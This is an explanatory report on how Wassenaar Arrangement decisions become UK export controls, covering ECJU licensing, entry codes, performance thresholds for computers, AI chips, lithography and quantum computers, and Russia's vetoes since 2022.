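# The UK Export Control Joint Unit and the Wassenaar Arrangement: controls on computers, chips and chipmaking equipment

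## How a Wassenaar decision becomes a British export control

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree which weapons and which dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses) their national export laws should control. The United Kingdom was a founder, and its Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) maintains the British version of the shared lists and handles applications from companies and universities that want to export listed items. The controls are seldom bans, but they require the exporter to have a licence, which the government may grant, refuse or attach conditions to.

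Decisions made at the Arrangement's meetings in Vienna have no legal force in Britain, so ministers have to write each change into domestic law. For dual-use items in Northern Ireland, the European Union makes the legal changes instead.

### The Arrangement and its lists

Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a study for the US Congress, describes CoCom as an informal club whose members largely hid its work from the public. It had 17 members, including Britain, and a secretariat of about 30 people in an annex of the US embassy in Paris, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-proliferation group NTI. The members dissolved CoCom on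 31 March 1994 but kept its control lists in force at home while they negotiated a successor with a wider membership. Russia, once a target of the controls, joined the talks in 1995. That December, 28 states reached agreement in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague, and in July 1996, 33 states adopted the founding text, the Initial Elements.

Nine more states have joined since, most recently India. China is not a participating state. It applied in the 2000s, but the application stalled. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributes this to members' worries about Chinese proliferation and to China's fading interest.

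The participating states keep two lists. The Munitions List has 22 main entries for items specially designed for military use, from tanks to military satellites. The dual-use list has nine categories, with chips and chipmaking equipment in Category 3 (electronics) and most computers in Category 4. States also put some dual-use items on a Sensitive List and the most critical on a Very Sensitive List. These tiers determine how much information the states share. Under the 1996 text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a state reports licence refusals in aggregate twice a year for ordinary dual-use items and individually for sensitive ones.

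Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), deciding whether to allow an export is the "sole responsibility of each Participating State", and one government's refusal does not oblige any other to refuse. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Wassenaar lacks CoCom's rule against undercutting. However, a state that licenses a sensitive item after another member has refused an essentially identical sale within the past three years must notify all the members, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. Britain will therefore be told if another member licenses such a sale after Britain has refused it, but it cannot block the sale.

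### The yearly cycle

The lists normally change once a year. A government that wants to add an entry or loosen an existing one submits a proposal. National specialists negotiate the wording in the Experts Group, a subsidiary body, and send their recommendations to the Plenary of all 42 states, which usually meets in December. The Plenary decides by consensus, even on removals, so any one government can block a change. Russia has used this power to keep new entries off the lists. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the states dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems at the December 2025 Plenary because they no longer thought these items had military significance.

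If the members do not agree on a new list, the old one stays in force. In 2020 they cancelled all their meetings because of the pandemic, so the 2019 editions of both lists remained in force.

The negotiations are confidential, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page. Outsiders get only the new edition of the lists, a summary of changes and a short statement from the chair. Anyone is free to copy the finished lists. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of the secretariat, encourages non-members to do so, calls the lists "a public good" and says the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries.

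### Britain in Vienna

Diplomats in Vienna and officials from London represent Britain, which formally has the same say as smaller members such as Malta. Members can gain some extra influence by drafting texts and chairing meetings. Britain's Ambassador Leigh Turner chaired the Plenary of 5–6 December 2018, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2018 Outcomes* (2018). That meeting adopted new controls, including some on quantum-resistant cryptography, and relaxed those on some lasers and infrared cameras because the civil market had changed. Britain also chaired the annual meeting of licensing and enforcement officers in 2018 and kept the chair for 2019. Other states held all the main chairs in 2025 and 2026.

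British proposals are harder to trace because the Arrangement does not publish who proposed what. The best-known candidate is the 2013 control on "intrusion software", meaning tools for getting into computers and phones undetected. Writers on surveillance technology usually credit it to Britain. NTI's chronology lists new controls on surveillance tools under that year's Plenary without a sponsor, so the British origin is plausible but still rests on secondary accounts.

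The later history of those controls is better documented, and it illustrates how loosely a consensus decision binds members. The US government joined the consensus in December 2013 but did not propose rules to implement it until May 2015. In March 2016 it accepted that the members needed to renegotiate the text. NTI describes the Arrangement as a voluntary association with no treaty and no formal means of enforcing compliance.

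### The Export Control Joint Unit

ECJU is part of the trade department and brings together officials from that department, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and the Ministry of Defence. Throughout 2025 the parent department was the Department for Business and Trade. In October 2026 GOV.UK, the government's website, listed it as the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

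An exporter checks whether an item matches an entry on the list, then applies online, giving the technical details and the identity of the end user. At the time of the May 2025 changes, the application system was SPIRE, according to ECJU's notice to exporters *NTE 2025/13* (2025). ECJU's staff check the classification and send the case to advisers. Foreign Office officials look at the destination, including its human rights record and its neighbours, while the Ministry of Defence advises on military and technical risk. They judge each case against eight published Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, which ministers last revised in December 2021. The criteria include Britain's international obligations, human rights in the destination, the security of the UK and its allies, and the risk that the buyer will divert the goods. Diversion is probably the hardest of these to assess for an advanced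 chip, because the same chip can be used in a hospital's data centre or a weapons laboratory's.

Legally, the Secretary of State issues the licence. For lower-risk trade, exporters can use an open general export licence, a published licence that lets those who register send listed items to listed countries without applying case by case.

### The legal chain

Parliament gave ministers their basic powers in the Export Control Act 2002. They may control goods on grounds that include possible harm to the national security of the UK or a friendly state. Ministers used the Act to make the Export Control Order 2008. Schedule 2 of the Order contains the British military list, and Schedule 3 contains national controls on dual-use items, which Britain adopts without agreement in a multilateral regime.

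Most Wassenaar dual-use entries are in Annex I of Regulation 428/2009, not in either schedule. The regulation began as EU law, and while Britain was a member state, the EU copied Wassenaar decisions into the annex for all its members. After leaving the EU, Britain kept the regulation for England, Wales and Scotland and adapted it. Article 1 of *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), as the UK government now publishes it, "sets up a United Kingdom regime". The regulation is now usually called the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation.

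Ministers amend both texts by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation. The instrument for the May 2025 changes followed the "made negative" procedure, according to the UK Parliament's *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) page. Under this procedure, a minister signs the regulations and lays them before Parliament, and they stay in force unless either House votes to annul them. Individual amendments can be very small. One earlier instrument, in the version the UK government publishes, puts quotation marks around the word "program" in the definition of "intrusion software", because quotation marks in the list mark a defined term.

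This process receives little outside scrutiny. For the 2024 update, ministers held no formal consultation and prepared no full impact assessment. The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) justifies this on the grounds that routine list changes are "largely technical in nature" and that Britain has already committed itself to them. That is fair for most entries, but the prior commitment also means that the real choice is made in a confidential negotiation, and MPs first see the text when any change would depart from what Britain agreed.

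Northern Ireland has a different dual-use list from Great Britain. Under the Windsor Framework, the 2023 agreement between the UK and the EU, it continues to follow many EU rules on goods, including the dual-use law, so that trade can cross the Irish land border without checks. When the EU replaced Regulation 428/2009 with Regulation 2021/821 in 2021, Northern Ireland moved to the new law while Great Britain stayed with the old one. The European Commission updates the EU list by delegated regulation, which takes effect after two months in which the Council and the European Parliament may object, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains. These updates apply in Northern Ireland without a British minister's signature. The UK government still issues the licences, and its *Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations)* (2025), since revoked, cites the assimilated regulation as its authority for dual-use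 goods in Great Britain and the EU regulation for those in Northern Ireland. The 2008 Order, which contains the military list, extends to the whole United Kingdom.

### How to read an entry

ECJU's consolidated list brings these texts together for exporters, but it has no legal force. Each dual-use entry in Annex I has a code, such as 4A003. The first digit is the category, here computers. The letter shows the kind of item: A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, which here means the information needed to develop, make or use an item. Software for chipmaking equipment is therefore under 3D, and the technology for it is under 3E. The third character usually shows where the control came from.

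| Third character | Usual origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wassenaar Arrangement | 4A003, computers |
| 1 | Missile Technology Control Regime | 1C116, maraging steels |
| 2 | Nuclear Suppliers Group | 6A225, velocity interferometers |
| 3 | Australia Group (chemical and biological items) | 2B352, biological equipment |
| 4 | Chemical Weapons Convention | 1C450, toxic chemicals |
| 5 | Outside the regimes' agreed lists | 3A501, certain integrated circuits |

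The last two digits number the entry, and any letters and figures after them mark its sub-paragraphs. Wassenaar's list numbers 4A003 as 4.A.3, so the two are easy to match. A zero as the third character usually means that the control comes from Wassenaar. The most obvious exceptions are in Category 0, where nuclear entries such as 0B004 have the zero but come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

For that reason, the margin marks are a safer guide to a control's origin. In the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), [W] beneath a code means the control comes from Wassenaar, [WS] means the item is on the Sensitive List, and [WVS] means it is on the Very Sensitive List. An asterisk after the letters means the details are in the source text.

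### From Vienna to London: the spacecraft definitions

A revised definition of "spacecraft" went from Wassenaar decision to British export control in 2024 and 2025 with no public sign of a dispute. The Plenary agreed a new edition of the lists on 4–5 December 2024. "Spacecraft" had previously meant satellites and space probes, and the new edition added "space vehicles" and defined each of the three terms. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) mentions new munitions controls on sub-orbital spacecraft but not the revised definitions, which exporters had to find in the list itself.

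On 11 March 2025, the Export Control Joint Unit told exporters about the coming changes in *NTE 2025/06* (2025). The minister made *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) on 28 April and laid them before Parliament the next day. They came into force on 20 May, 166 days after the Plenary closed.

ECJU's notice listed the new definitions under "editorial amendments". The law firm Baker McKenzie, looking at the same change in the EU list, described the definition as "revised and broadened", which is more accurate because a change of wording in this list can alter who needs a licence. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that "spacecraft" also replaced "satellites" in two places. The broader term extends the control in 5E001.b.1, which covers technology for on-board telecommunications equipment. In a note to 5A001.a, the same substitution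 widens an exemption for certain on-board equipment.

The EU's update brought the new definitions into force in Northern Ireland on 15 November 2025, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025). For almost six months before that, a satellite company in Belfast and one in Glasgow had worked from different definitions of "spacecraft". Britain did not add the definition of "sub-orbital craft" to its military schedule until 16 December, a year after the Plenary.

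## What the entries on computers, chips and chipmaking equipment measure

Whether a computer, chip or chipmaking machine needs a British export licence usually depends on figures from its specification, such as a speed, a wavelength or an error rate. The British list marks its Wassenaar entries [W]. It also has 500-series entries for newer items missing from Wassenaar's list, mainly because Russia has vetoed additions since 2022, according to Mondaq's *The UK Continues to Expand Its Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

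The values below were in force on 16 December 2025. Ministers have since laid new regulations, SI 2026/1150, which were due to take effect on 1 December 2026. They update the controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, according to the official *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), as copied on the compliance website Mr. Sanctions. The notice gives no figures, so exporters need to check these values against the amended text.

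### Computers: Adjusted Peak Performance

Wassenaar's main entry for fast computers is 4A003. It controls digital computers with an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) above 70 weighted teraFLOPS (WT). One teraFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations, or calculations with decimal numbers, per second. APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, the precision that scientists typically use to simulate the weather or a nuclear explosion. The UK government list gives the formula:

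APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit operations, calculated by dividing the number it completes per clock cycle by the length of the cycle. W is a weight of 0.9 for a "vector processor" and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor has built-in instructions that calculate on whole rows of numbers at once, at least two vector units, and at least eight registers that each hold 64 numbers or more. The exporter adds processors together only if they run simultaneously and share memory through hardware, so a hundred office computers on a local network do not count as one machine. The limit is lower, at 24 WT, for software and technology used to develop or produce computers.

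This measure suits traditional supercomputers but can miss machines built for AI. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so developers mostly train and run them with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and chip designers have devoted more of their circuits to that arithmetic. Under the list's technical note, a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has a rate of zero, so a computer made only of such processors would have an APP of zero however fast it trained a model.

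Recent hardware comes close to that case. Nvidia, the American chip designer, rates a board of eight B300 chips at about 10 teraFLOPS for 64-bit arithmetic. Even at the higher weight, their APP is 9 WT, far below the limit in 4A003, and the server's ordinary processors add only a few more. Eight of Nvidia's older H100 chips reach about 536 teraFLOPS at 64 bits. If they share memory in the way the note describes, their APP is at least 161 WT, which exceeds the limit. The B300 board is nevertheless more than twice as fast at 16-bit work.

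Two Wassenaar entries do mention neural networks. The list controls "neural network integrated circuits" in 3A001.a.9 without defining them or setting a threshold. "Neural computers", in 4A004.b, are devices whose hardware can change the strength and number of connections between its components in response to earlier data. A graphics processor does not fit this description well, because it stores a network's weights as numbers in memory. In the British list, a note under 3A001.a.9 refers exporters of fast processors to 3A501.a.16.

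### Chips: Total Processing Performance

Most of Wassenaar's other entries for general-purpose chips measure qualities that matter in weapons and sensors. For example, they cover chips that withstand heavy radiation or work below −55°C or above 125°C, and converters that turn radio signals into digital data at high speed. None sets a limit on low-precision arithmetic.

The 500-series entry 3A501.a.16 does. It controls integrated circuits with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more, calculated as follows:

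TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. The formula doubles this number because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. An exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. The result covers all the processing units on the chip.

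Multiplying the speed by the bit length makes TPP comparable across number formats. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. Exporters must also use the speed for "dense" matrices. Many datasheets list a figure twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zero and the chip can skip them.

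The table gives both measures for the server versions of three Nvidia chips, calculated from Nvidia's peak ratings. The two ends of each APP range are the results at the two weights.

| Chip | 64-bit speed of eight chips (teraFLOPS) | APP of eight chips (WT) | 16-bit speed of one chip (teraFLOPS) | TPP of one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 156 | 47 to 140 | 312 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 536 | 161 to 482 | 989 | 15,824 |
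| B300 | 10 | 3 to 9 | 2,250 | at least 36,000 |

The H100 and B300 are well above the TPP threshold, while the A100 is below it. A server with eight A100s may still need a licence under 4A003, depending on whether the chips meet the definition of a vector processor.

Entry 4A507 extends the chip control to any computer, electronic assembly or component that contains at least one chip specified in 3A501.a.16. There is no separate threshold for the machine, so a workstation with one H100 is covered. A server full of A100s is not covered, however many it holds, because no single chip reaches 6,000. The British list also adds 4A507 to the Wassenaar entry for computer software, 4D001, which still has its [W] mark. The mark therefore shows that an entry came from Wassenaar, but not that Wassenaar agreed all of its wording.

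The United States also uses TPP, but with a lower threshold. Its main chip control starts at 4,800, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's summary, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The A100's TPP falls between the American and British thresholds.

This gap may explain an error in the British list. According to its technical note, a chip can meet the threshold of 6,000 with 750 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits or 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits. The first figure is correct, but the second should be 375 teraFLOPS, because 300 times 16 is only 4,800. That is the American threshold, so the drafters probably adapted an American example and updated only half of it. The mistake could mislead an exporter of A100s, which exceed 300 teraFLOPS but have a TPP below 6,000. An exporter who notices that the formula and the example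 conflict should check the regulation itself.

American officials also use TPP to decide how strictly to review an application. Since January 2026 they have been willing to consider some exports to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). The chip's total memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can exchange data with its memory, must also be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Baker McKenzie (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The British entry has no test of memory bandwidth, although faster memory often lets a chip run a large model faster at the same TPP.

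### The May 2025 change to the chip threshold

Britain introduced the chip control in April 2024 as national control PL9013.a.4. In March 2025 the Export Control Joint Unit announced a change to the control's technical parameters, aimed at high-end chips "most suitable for AI training". By May, the UK government was describing the same change as "administrative amendments" in its notice to exporters. The table compares the original wording, from the UK government's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, with the wording in the December 2025 list.

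| Parameter | April 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 6,000 or more | 6,000 or more |
| Data transfer rate | 600 gigabytes per second or more | No requirement |
| Bit length | Longest input or output | Longest input to the multiplication |
| Processing units | Digital and analogue | Digital only |

The May 2025 amendment probably made most or all of these changes, because the Export Control Joint Unit described what happened in December as moving the entry to the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation.

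The changes to the chip entry were more than "administrative". The 2024 wording covered only chips with both a high total processing performance (TPP) and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, had the same 16-bit speed as the H100 but slower connections, at 400 gigabytes per second, so the original British control did not cover it. With the transfer-rate test removed, its TPP alone brings it under 3A501.a.16.

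The new definition of bit length has the opposite effect. An A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers but can add up the results in 32 bits. Read literally, the 2024 wording required the exporter to count 32 bits, which gives a TPP of 9,984. The chip's connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 therefore appears to have met the original test, but it does not meet the current one. Overall, the change tightened the control on fast chips with slow connections and relaxed it for some older or less powerful ones.

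### Lithography machines

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The smaller the details it can print, the more transistors fit on a chip. Both the Wassenaar entry, 3B001, and the 500-series entry, 3B501, use the same formula for the smallest detail, the minimum resolvable feature size (MRF):

MRF = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. K represents everything else that affects the result, such as the quality of the light-sensitive coating, and the lists fix its value so that exporters do not have to argue about it. The two entries use different values for K, which changes the outcome for the most advanced deep ultraviolet machines.

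These machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which they achieve by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. In 3B001, K is 0.35:

193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nm

The Wassenaar limit is 45 nm or less, so the machine is outside the control. To reach 45 nm on this formula, its numerical aperture would have to be about 1.5, which is more than a lens in water can achieve. In 3B501, K is 0.25, the theoretical minimum for a single exposure:

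193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 = 36 nm

The machine now passes the resolution test, as does any 193 nm machine with a numerical aperture of about 1.07 or more. That includes most machines that use water but excludes those that work in air, whose numerical aperture cannot exceed 1.

To fall under 3B501, a 193 nm machine must meet the resolution limit and also have a "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.5 nm or less. This is how accurately the machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. Overlay matters because chipmakers can print details finer than 36 nm by splitting a dense pattern into several exposures, as long as the exposures line up. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, rates its NXT:1980Di at 1.6 nm and the neighbouring model, the NXT:2000i, at 1.4 nm, so only the NXT:2000i meets the overlay limit.

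Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, were already covered by 3B001, so they needed no new entry. 3B001 covers any machine that prints chip patterns using light with a wavelength below 193 nm, whatever its resolution, and EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The 500 series repeats this wavelength test but applies it only to machines outside 3B001, so it adds little. It does extend the controls on masks, the stencils that hold the circuit pattern. Wassenaar covers masks for chips in 3A001 and the blank plates from which manufacturers make EUV masks. The 500 series adds EUV masks for other chips and the thin membranes that keep dust off these masks.

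### Gate-all-around transistors

A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. In the previous generation of advanced chips, the gate touches the channel on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, it surrounds the channel, which reduces leakage and lets designers make the transistor smaller.

Wassenaar entry 3D006 controls software specially designed to develop chips with gate-all-around transistors, if it can turn a description of a circuit's logic into a physical layout or optimise the circuit's power use or timing. Wassenaar has no matching entry for the knowledge needed to manufacture these chips. The 500-series entry 3E505 covers technology for developing or producing any chip with gate-all-around transistors, whatever its speed. It includes "process recipes", which are the temperatures, pressures and other settings for each production step, but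 excludes technology for maintaining the tools. 3E505 overlaps with some existing Wassenaar entries, such as 3E002, which controls technology for making certain fast processor cores, whatever kind of transistor they use.

Some 500-series equipment entries are relevant to the same transistors. To make the channels, a chipmaker usually grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium to leave thin sheets of silicon. Entry 3B501.a.4 covers machines that grow these materials below 685°C after cleaning the wafer in a separate chamber. Entry 3B501.k covers etching machines that can remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. It also covers etching machines with pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately heated or cooled zones.

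The entries for deposition equipment, which adds thin layers of metal or insulator to a wafer, mostly describe manufacturing steps. One covers equipment designed to deposit tungsten one atomic layer at a time in channels less than 40 nm wide. Others list sequences of steps with their temperatures and pressures. The entries are precise about the process but probably harder to apply than a limit on wavelength, because officials have to establish what a machine was designed to do.

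### Quantum computers

Wassenaar's computer category has no entry for quantum computers. The 500-series entry 4A506 controls them according to their size and accuracy. Size means the number of working physical qubits, the quantum equivalents of bits. Accuracy means the average error of a controlled-NOT gate, an operation that flips one qubit depending on the state of another. A larger machine falls under the control at a higher error rate:

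| Physical qubits | Controlled if the error is at or below |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

At an error rate of 0.2%, the entry therefore covers a machine with 250 qubits but not one with 150. The control probably starts at 34 qubits because an ordinary computer can simulate smaller machines. Storing the full state of 34 qubits takes about 17 billion numbers, or 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, and every extra qubit doubles the total.

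Qubits count only if the operator can control and read them and the machine can perform operations between any pair, directly or through other qubits. The entry excludes quantum annealers, which solve optimisation problems by settling into a low-energy state rather than by running sequences of gates.

Other 500-series entries cover equipment and materials for building quantum computers. They include chips that work at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder, powerful refrigerators for temperatures within 0.1 degrees of absolute zero, and silicon purified to contain almost entirely one isotope. Entry 4A506 itself also covers qubit chips and control components specially designed for the machines in the table. The related software and technology entries apply to these parts but not to the complete computer. For example, an exporter needs a licence to send abroad the technology for producing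 a controlled qubit chip, but 4E001 does not list the equivalent technology for the assembled machine.

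## What Russia's veto has stopped and what still passes

Much of the Wassenaar Arrangement's ordinary work has continued since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Members have amended their control lists at every Plenary since then. Each amendment needed Russia's consent, and Russia gave it. At the same Plenaries, members failed to agree on controls for quantum computers, fast AI chips and several kinds of chipmaking equipment, and Western officials mostly blame Russia for that.

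### How the vetoes became known

Because the negotiations are confidential, outsiders cannot look up how Russia voted, and the chair's statements leave out the proposals that failed.

The most direct testimony comes from Alan Estevez, then the US under secretary responsible for export controls. In its review of 2023, SIPRI cites his talk on the subject at a public event and says Russia "reportedly blocked" US proposals on certain quantum technologies. Estevez was hardly neutral, but he was in a good position to know why his own government's proposals had failed. The Dutch evidence is weaker because it is a forecast made before any vote. In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister planned to propose controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, but thought consensus unlikely and warned that Russia might block them.

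EU officials have blamed Russia more directly. In May 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, then the European Commission's trade chief, spoke of controls "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*. His wording implies that only Russia objected to texts the other members had settled. When the European Commission (2025) updated the EU list, it wrote that the regimes had made few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour. It added that the EU's member states had told it on 23 May 2025 that they all accepted further commitments, including as Wassenaar members.

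Every EU state except Cyprus belongs to Wassenaar, so at least 26 of the 42 participating states supported those commitments. The notification doesn't give the positions of India, Turkey, South Africa or the other members outside the EU, so Russia may not always have been the only state opposed.

Outsiders can also try to infer what Russia blocked from the 500-series entries, which the EU first added to its list in November 2025, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *EU updates dual-use control list*. These entries are good evidence of what governments wanted to control, but weaker evidence of who stopped them. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) shows how easily the two are confused. Drawing on a European Parliament research briefing, it reports that the EU had listed technologies blocked by Russia, then gives the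 new categories, which include peptide synthesisers. But those machines have an Australia Group code, and Russia does not belong to the Australia Group, so it could not have vetoed controls on them there.

### The Plenaries from 2022 to 2025

Russia was still agreeing to changes in the computer category at the first Plenary after the invasion, held on 30 November and 1 December 2022. Members had submitted 105 national proposals during that year's review, according to Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes* (2023), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) announced new controls on supersonic flight technology and rim-driven motors for submarines, and updated controls on high-performance computers. The US rule that carried out these decisions changed 4D001 and 4E001, the entries for computer software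 and technology, according to *Dual Use Export Controls Updated*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The members also removed "validity notes" from the entries on sub-orbital craft, lawful interception technology and digital investigation tools. If these notes set expiry dates, as their name suggests, Russia could have let all three controls lapse by withholding its consent. Proposals on quantum technologies, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), communications interception and drone jamming remained under discussion.

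The 2023 Plenary, which India chaired on 30 November, is the strongest evidence that Russia has not blocked everything. Russia reportedly vetoed controls on quantum technologies that year, and the Dutch minister's warning about chipmaking machines came in the same year. Yet the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) includes a new control on equipment for producing "certain electronic components" and updated controls on high-performance electronic equipment. The wording is too general to identify the machines, but it shows that Russia was willing to accept some new controls on electronics manufacturing.

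In December 2024 the members added technology for producing metal alloy powders used in high-performance additive manufacturing, and clarified an entry on coated substrates for making semiconductors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The EU's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* lists the Wassenaar changes alongside the new 500-series entries. Ultrasonic atomisation, which makes powder by vibrating molten metal into droplets, was added to 1C002, an existing entry with a Wassenaar code, while the 3D-printing machines went into a new 500-series entry, 2B510.

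The contrast is sharper in electronics, where Wassenaar updated the technical specifications of one existing entry, for real-time oscilloscopes, while the EU added 18 entries and sub-entries in the 500 series, including cryogenic cooling systems and scanning electron microscopes. Changes to existing entries seem to pass much more easily than controls on new subjects.

The December 2025 Plenary produced the least. For the first time since the invasion, the chair's statement named no new controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement reported updates to entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of obsolete entries. The statement lists only a selection of changes, so the full lists, published on 5 December according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), could contain smaller additions.

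SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes the failure to agree on "several control list additions" in 2025 to a Russian veto. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the EU expanded its own list again in September 2026, partly with commitments its members had accepted within Wassenaar. The new items include machines for cleaning single wafers and equipment for developing and inspecting extreme ultraviolet masks. The backlog of chipmaking controls that Wassenaar has not agreed on has therefore probably grown.

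South Korea chairs the next Plenary, which the members scheduled for December 2026 to coincide with the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. As of 5 December 2026, no outcome appears to be public.

Russia has also blocked decisions unrelated to the control lists. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) quotes a Montenegrin government document as saying that Russia "has been obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time". In the missile and nuclear regimes, Russia also prevented agreement on new chairs and public statements. Wassenaar's chair has still passed from India to Italy, Japan and South Korea, and its Plenary statement is issued in the chair's name, so the members do not need to agree on one.

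### Russia's reasons

Russia's own account of its conduct since 2022 is harder to document than the accusations against it, but older Russian texts show what the government wanted from membership. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary* (2004) described the Arrangement's purpose much as Western members do, as promoting responsible transfers and preventing destabilising accumulations of arms. In 2016 Revenko and Revenko, scholars at Russian state universities, one of which belongs to the foreign ministry, wrote more candidly about the national interest. *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Russian High-Tech Export* says membership helps Russia maintain its international status, take part in decisions that affect it, and make sure the forum does not target it.

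That last aim has a basis in Wassenaar's rules, under which the Arrangement is "not directed against any state or group of states". But Brockmann notes that after the invasion, the United States, the EU and their partners drew partly on the regimes' control lists to decide which dual-use goods to keep from Russia. A Russian official could reasonably expect any new entry on those lists to end up in the next round of sanctions. This is an inference about motive, and it doesn't explain why Russia accepted the new controls on submarine motors, which carried the same risk.

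### Other causes of delay

Wassenaar's members were slow to add new entries before the war. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. By 2023, members had been discussing some of the emerging technologies for several years. Brockmann, citing an October 2022 presentation by Wassenaar's secretariat, expected the proposals on quantum technologies and additive manufacturing to need more time "irrespective of the geopolitical situation".

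Part of the difficulty is technical, because a control entry needs a threshold, and in a fast-moving field that threshold may be out of date before 42 governments have approved it. Britain didn't need any other government's consent for its national control on AI chips, but still had to rewrite it 13 months after adopting it.

The members also have different commercial interests, which can cause disagreements that don't involve Russia. CSIS reports that European governments are wary of controls that openly target China, because they fear for their trade and investment there and don't want rules that mainly benefit American companies. The Netherlands had cooperated with Washington on restricting sales to China of the most advanced machines made by the Dutch company ASML. In October 2023, according to WorldECR, the United States on its own extended its controls to two older generations of lithography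 equipment that only ASML makes.

In March 2025 the US commerce department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, SIPRI wrote in June 2026. Having fewer American experts in Vienna would slow work on difficult entries even if Russia withdrew every objection.

In 2022, ordinary slowness could explain the missing quantum controls. By May 2025, the gaps were harder to explain this way, because at least 26 members had accepted a set of commitments that were still not on the shared list. A Russian veto is the most likely explanation for those items, and both the Commission and SIPRI give it.

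### Expulsion, a new regime or Wassenaar minus one

Expelling Russia would be the simplest solution if it were possible. Russia invaded Ukraine, another participating state, and its continued presence in a body meant to prevent destabilising arms build-ups is awkward to defend. The remaining 41 members would keep the secretariat, the lists and the national laws that refer to them, and could adopt the blocked entries at their next meeting.

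Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling members, and CSIS points out that creating one or removing a member would need the agreement of all 42 states, including Russia. Precedents elsewhere are rare, though CSIS mentions the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016. Trying to expel Russia could also alienate other members and leave the Arrangement without several of them.

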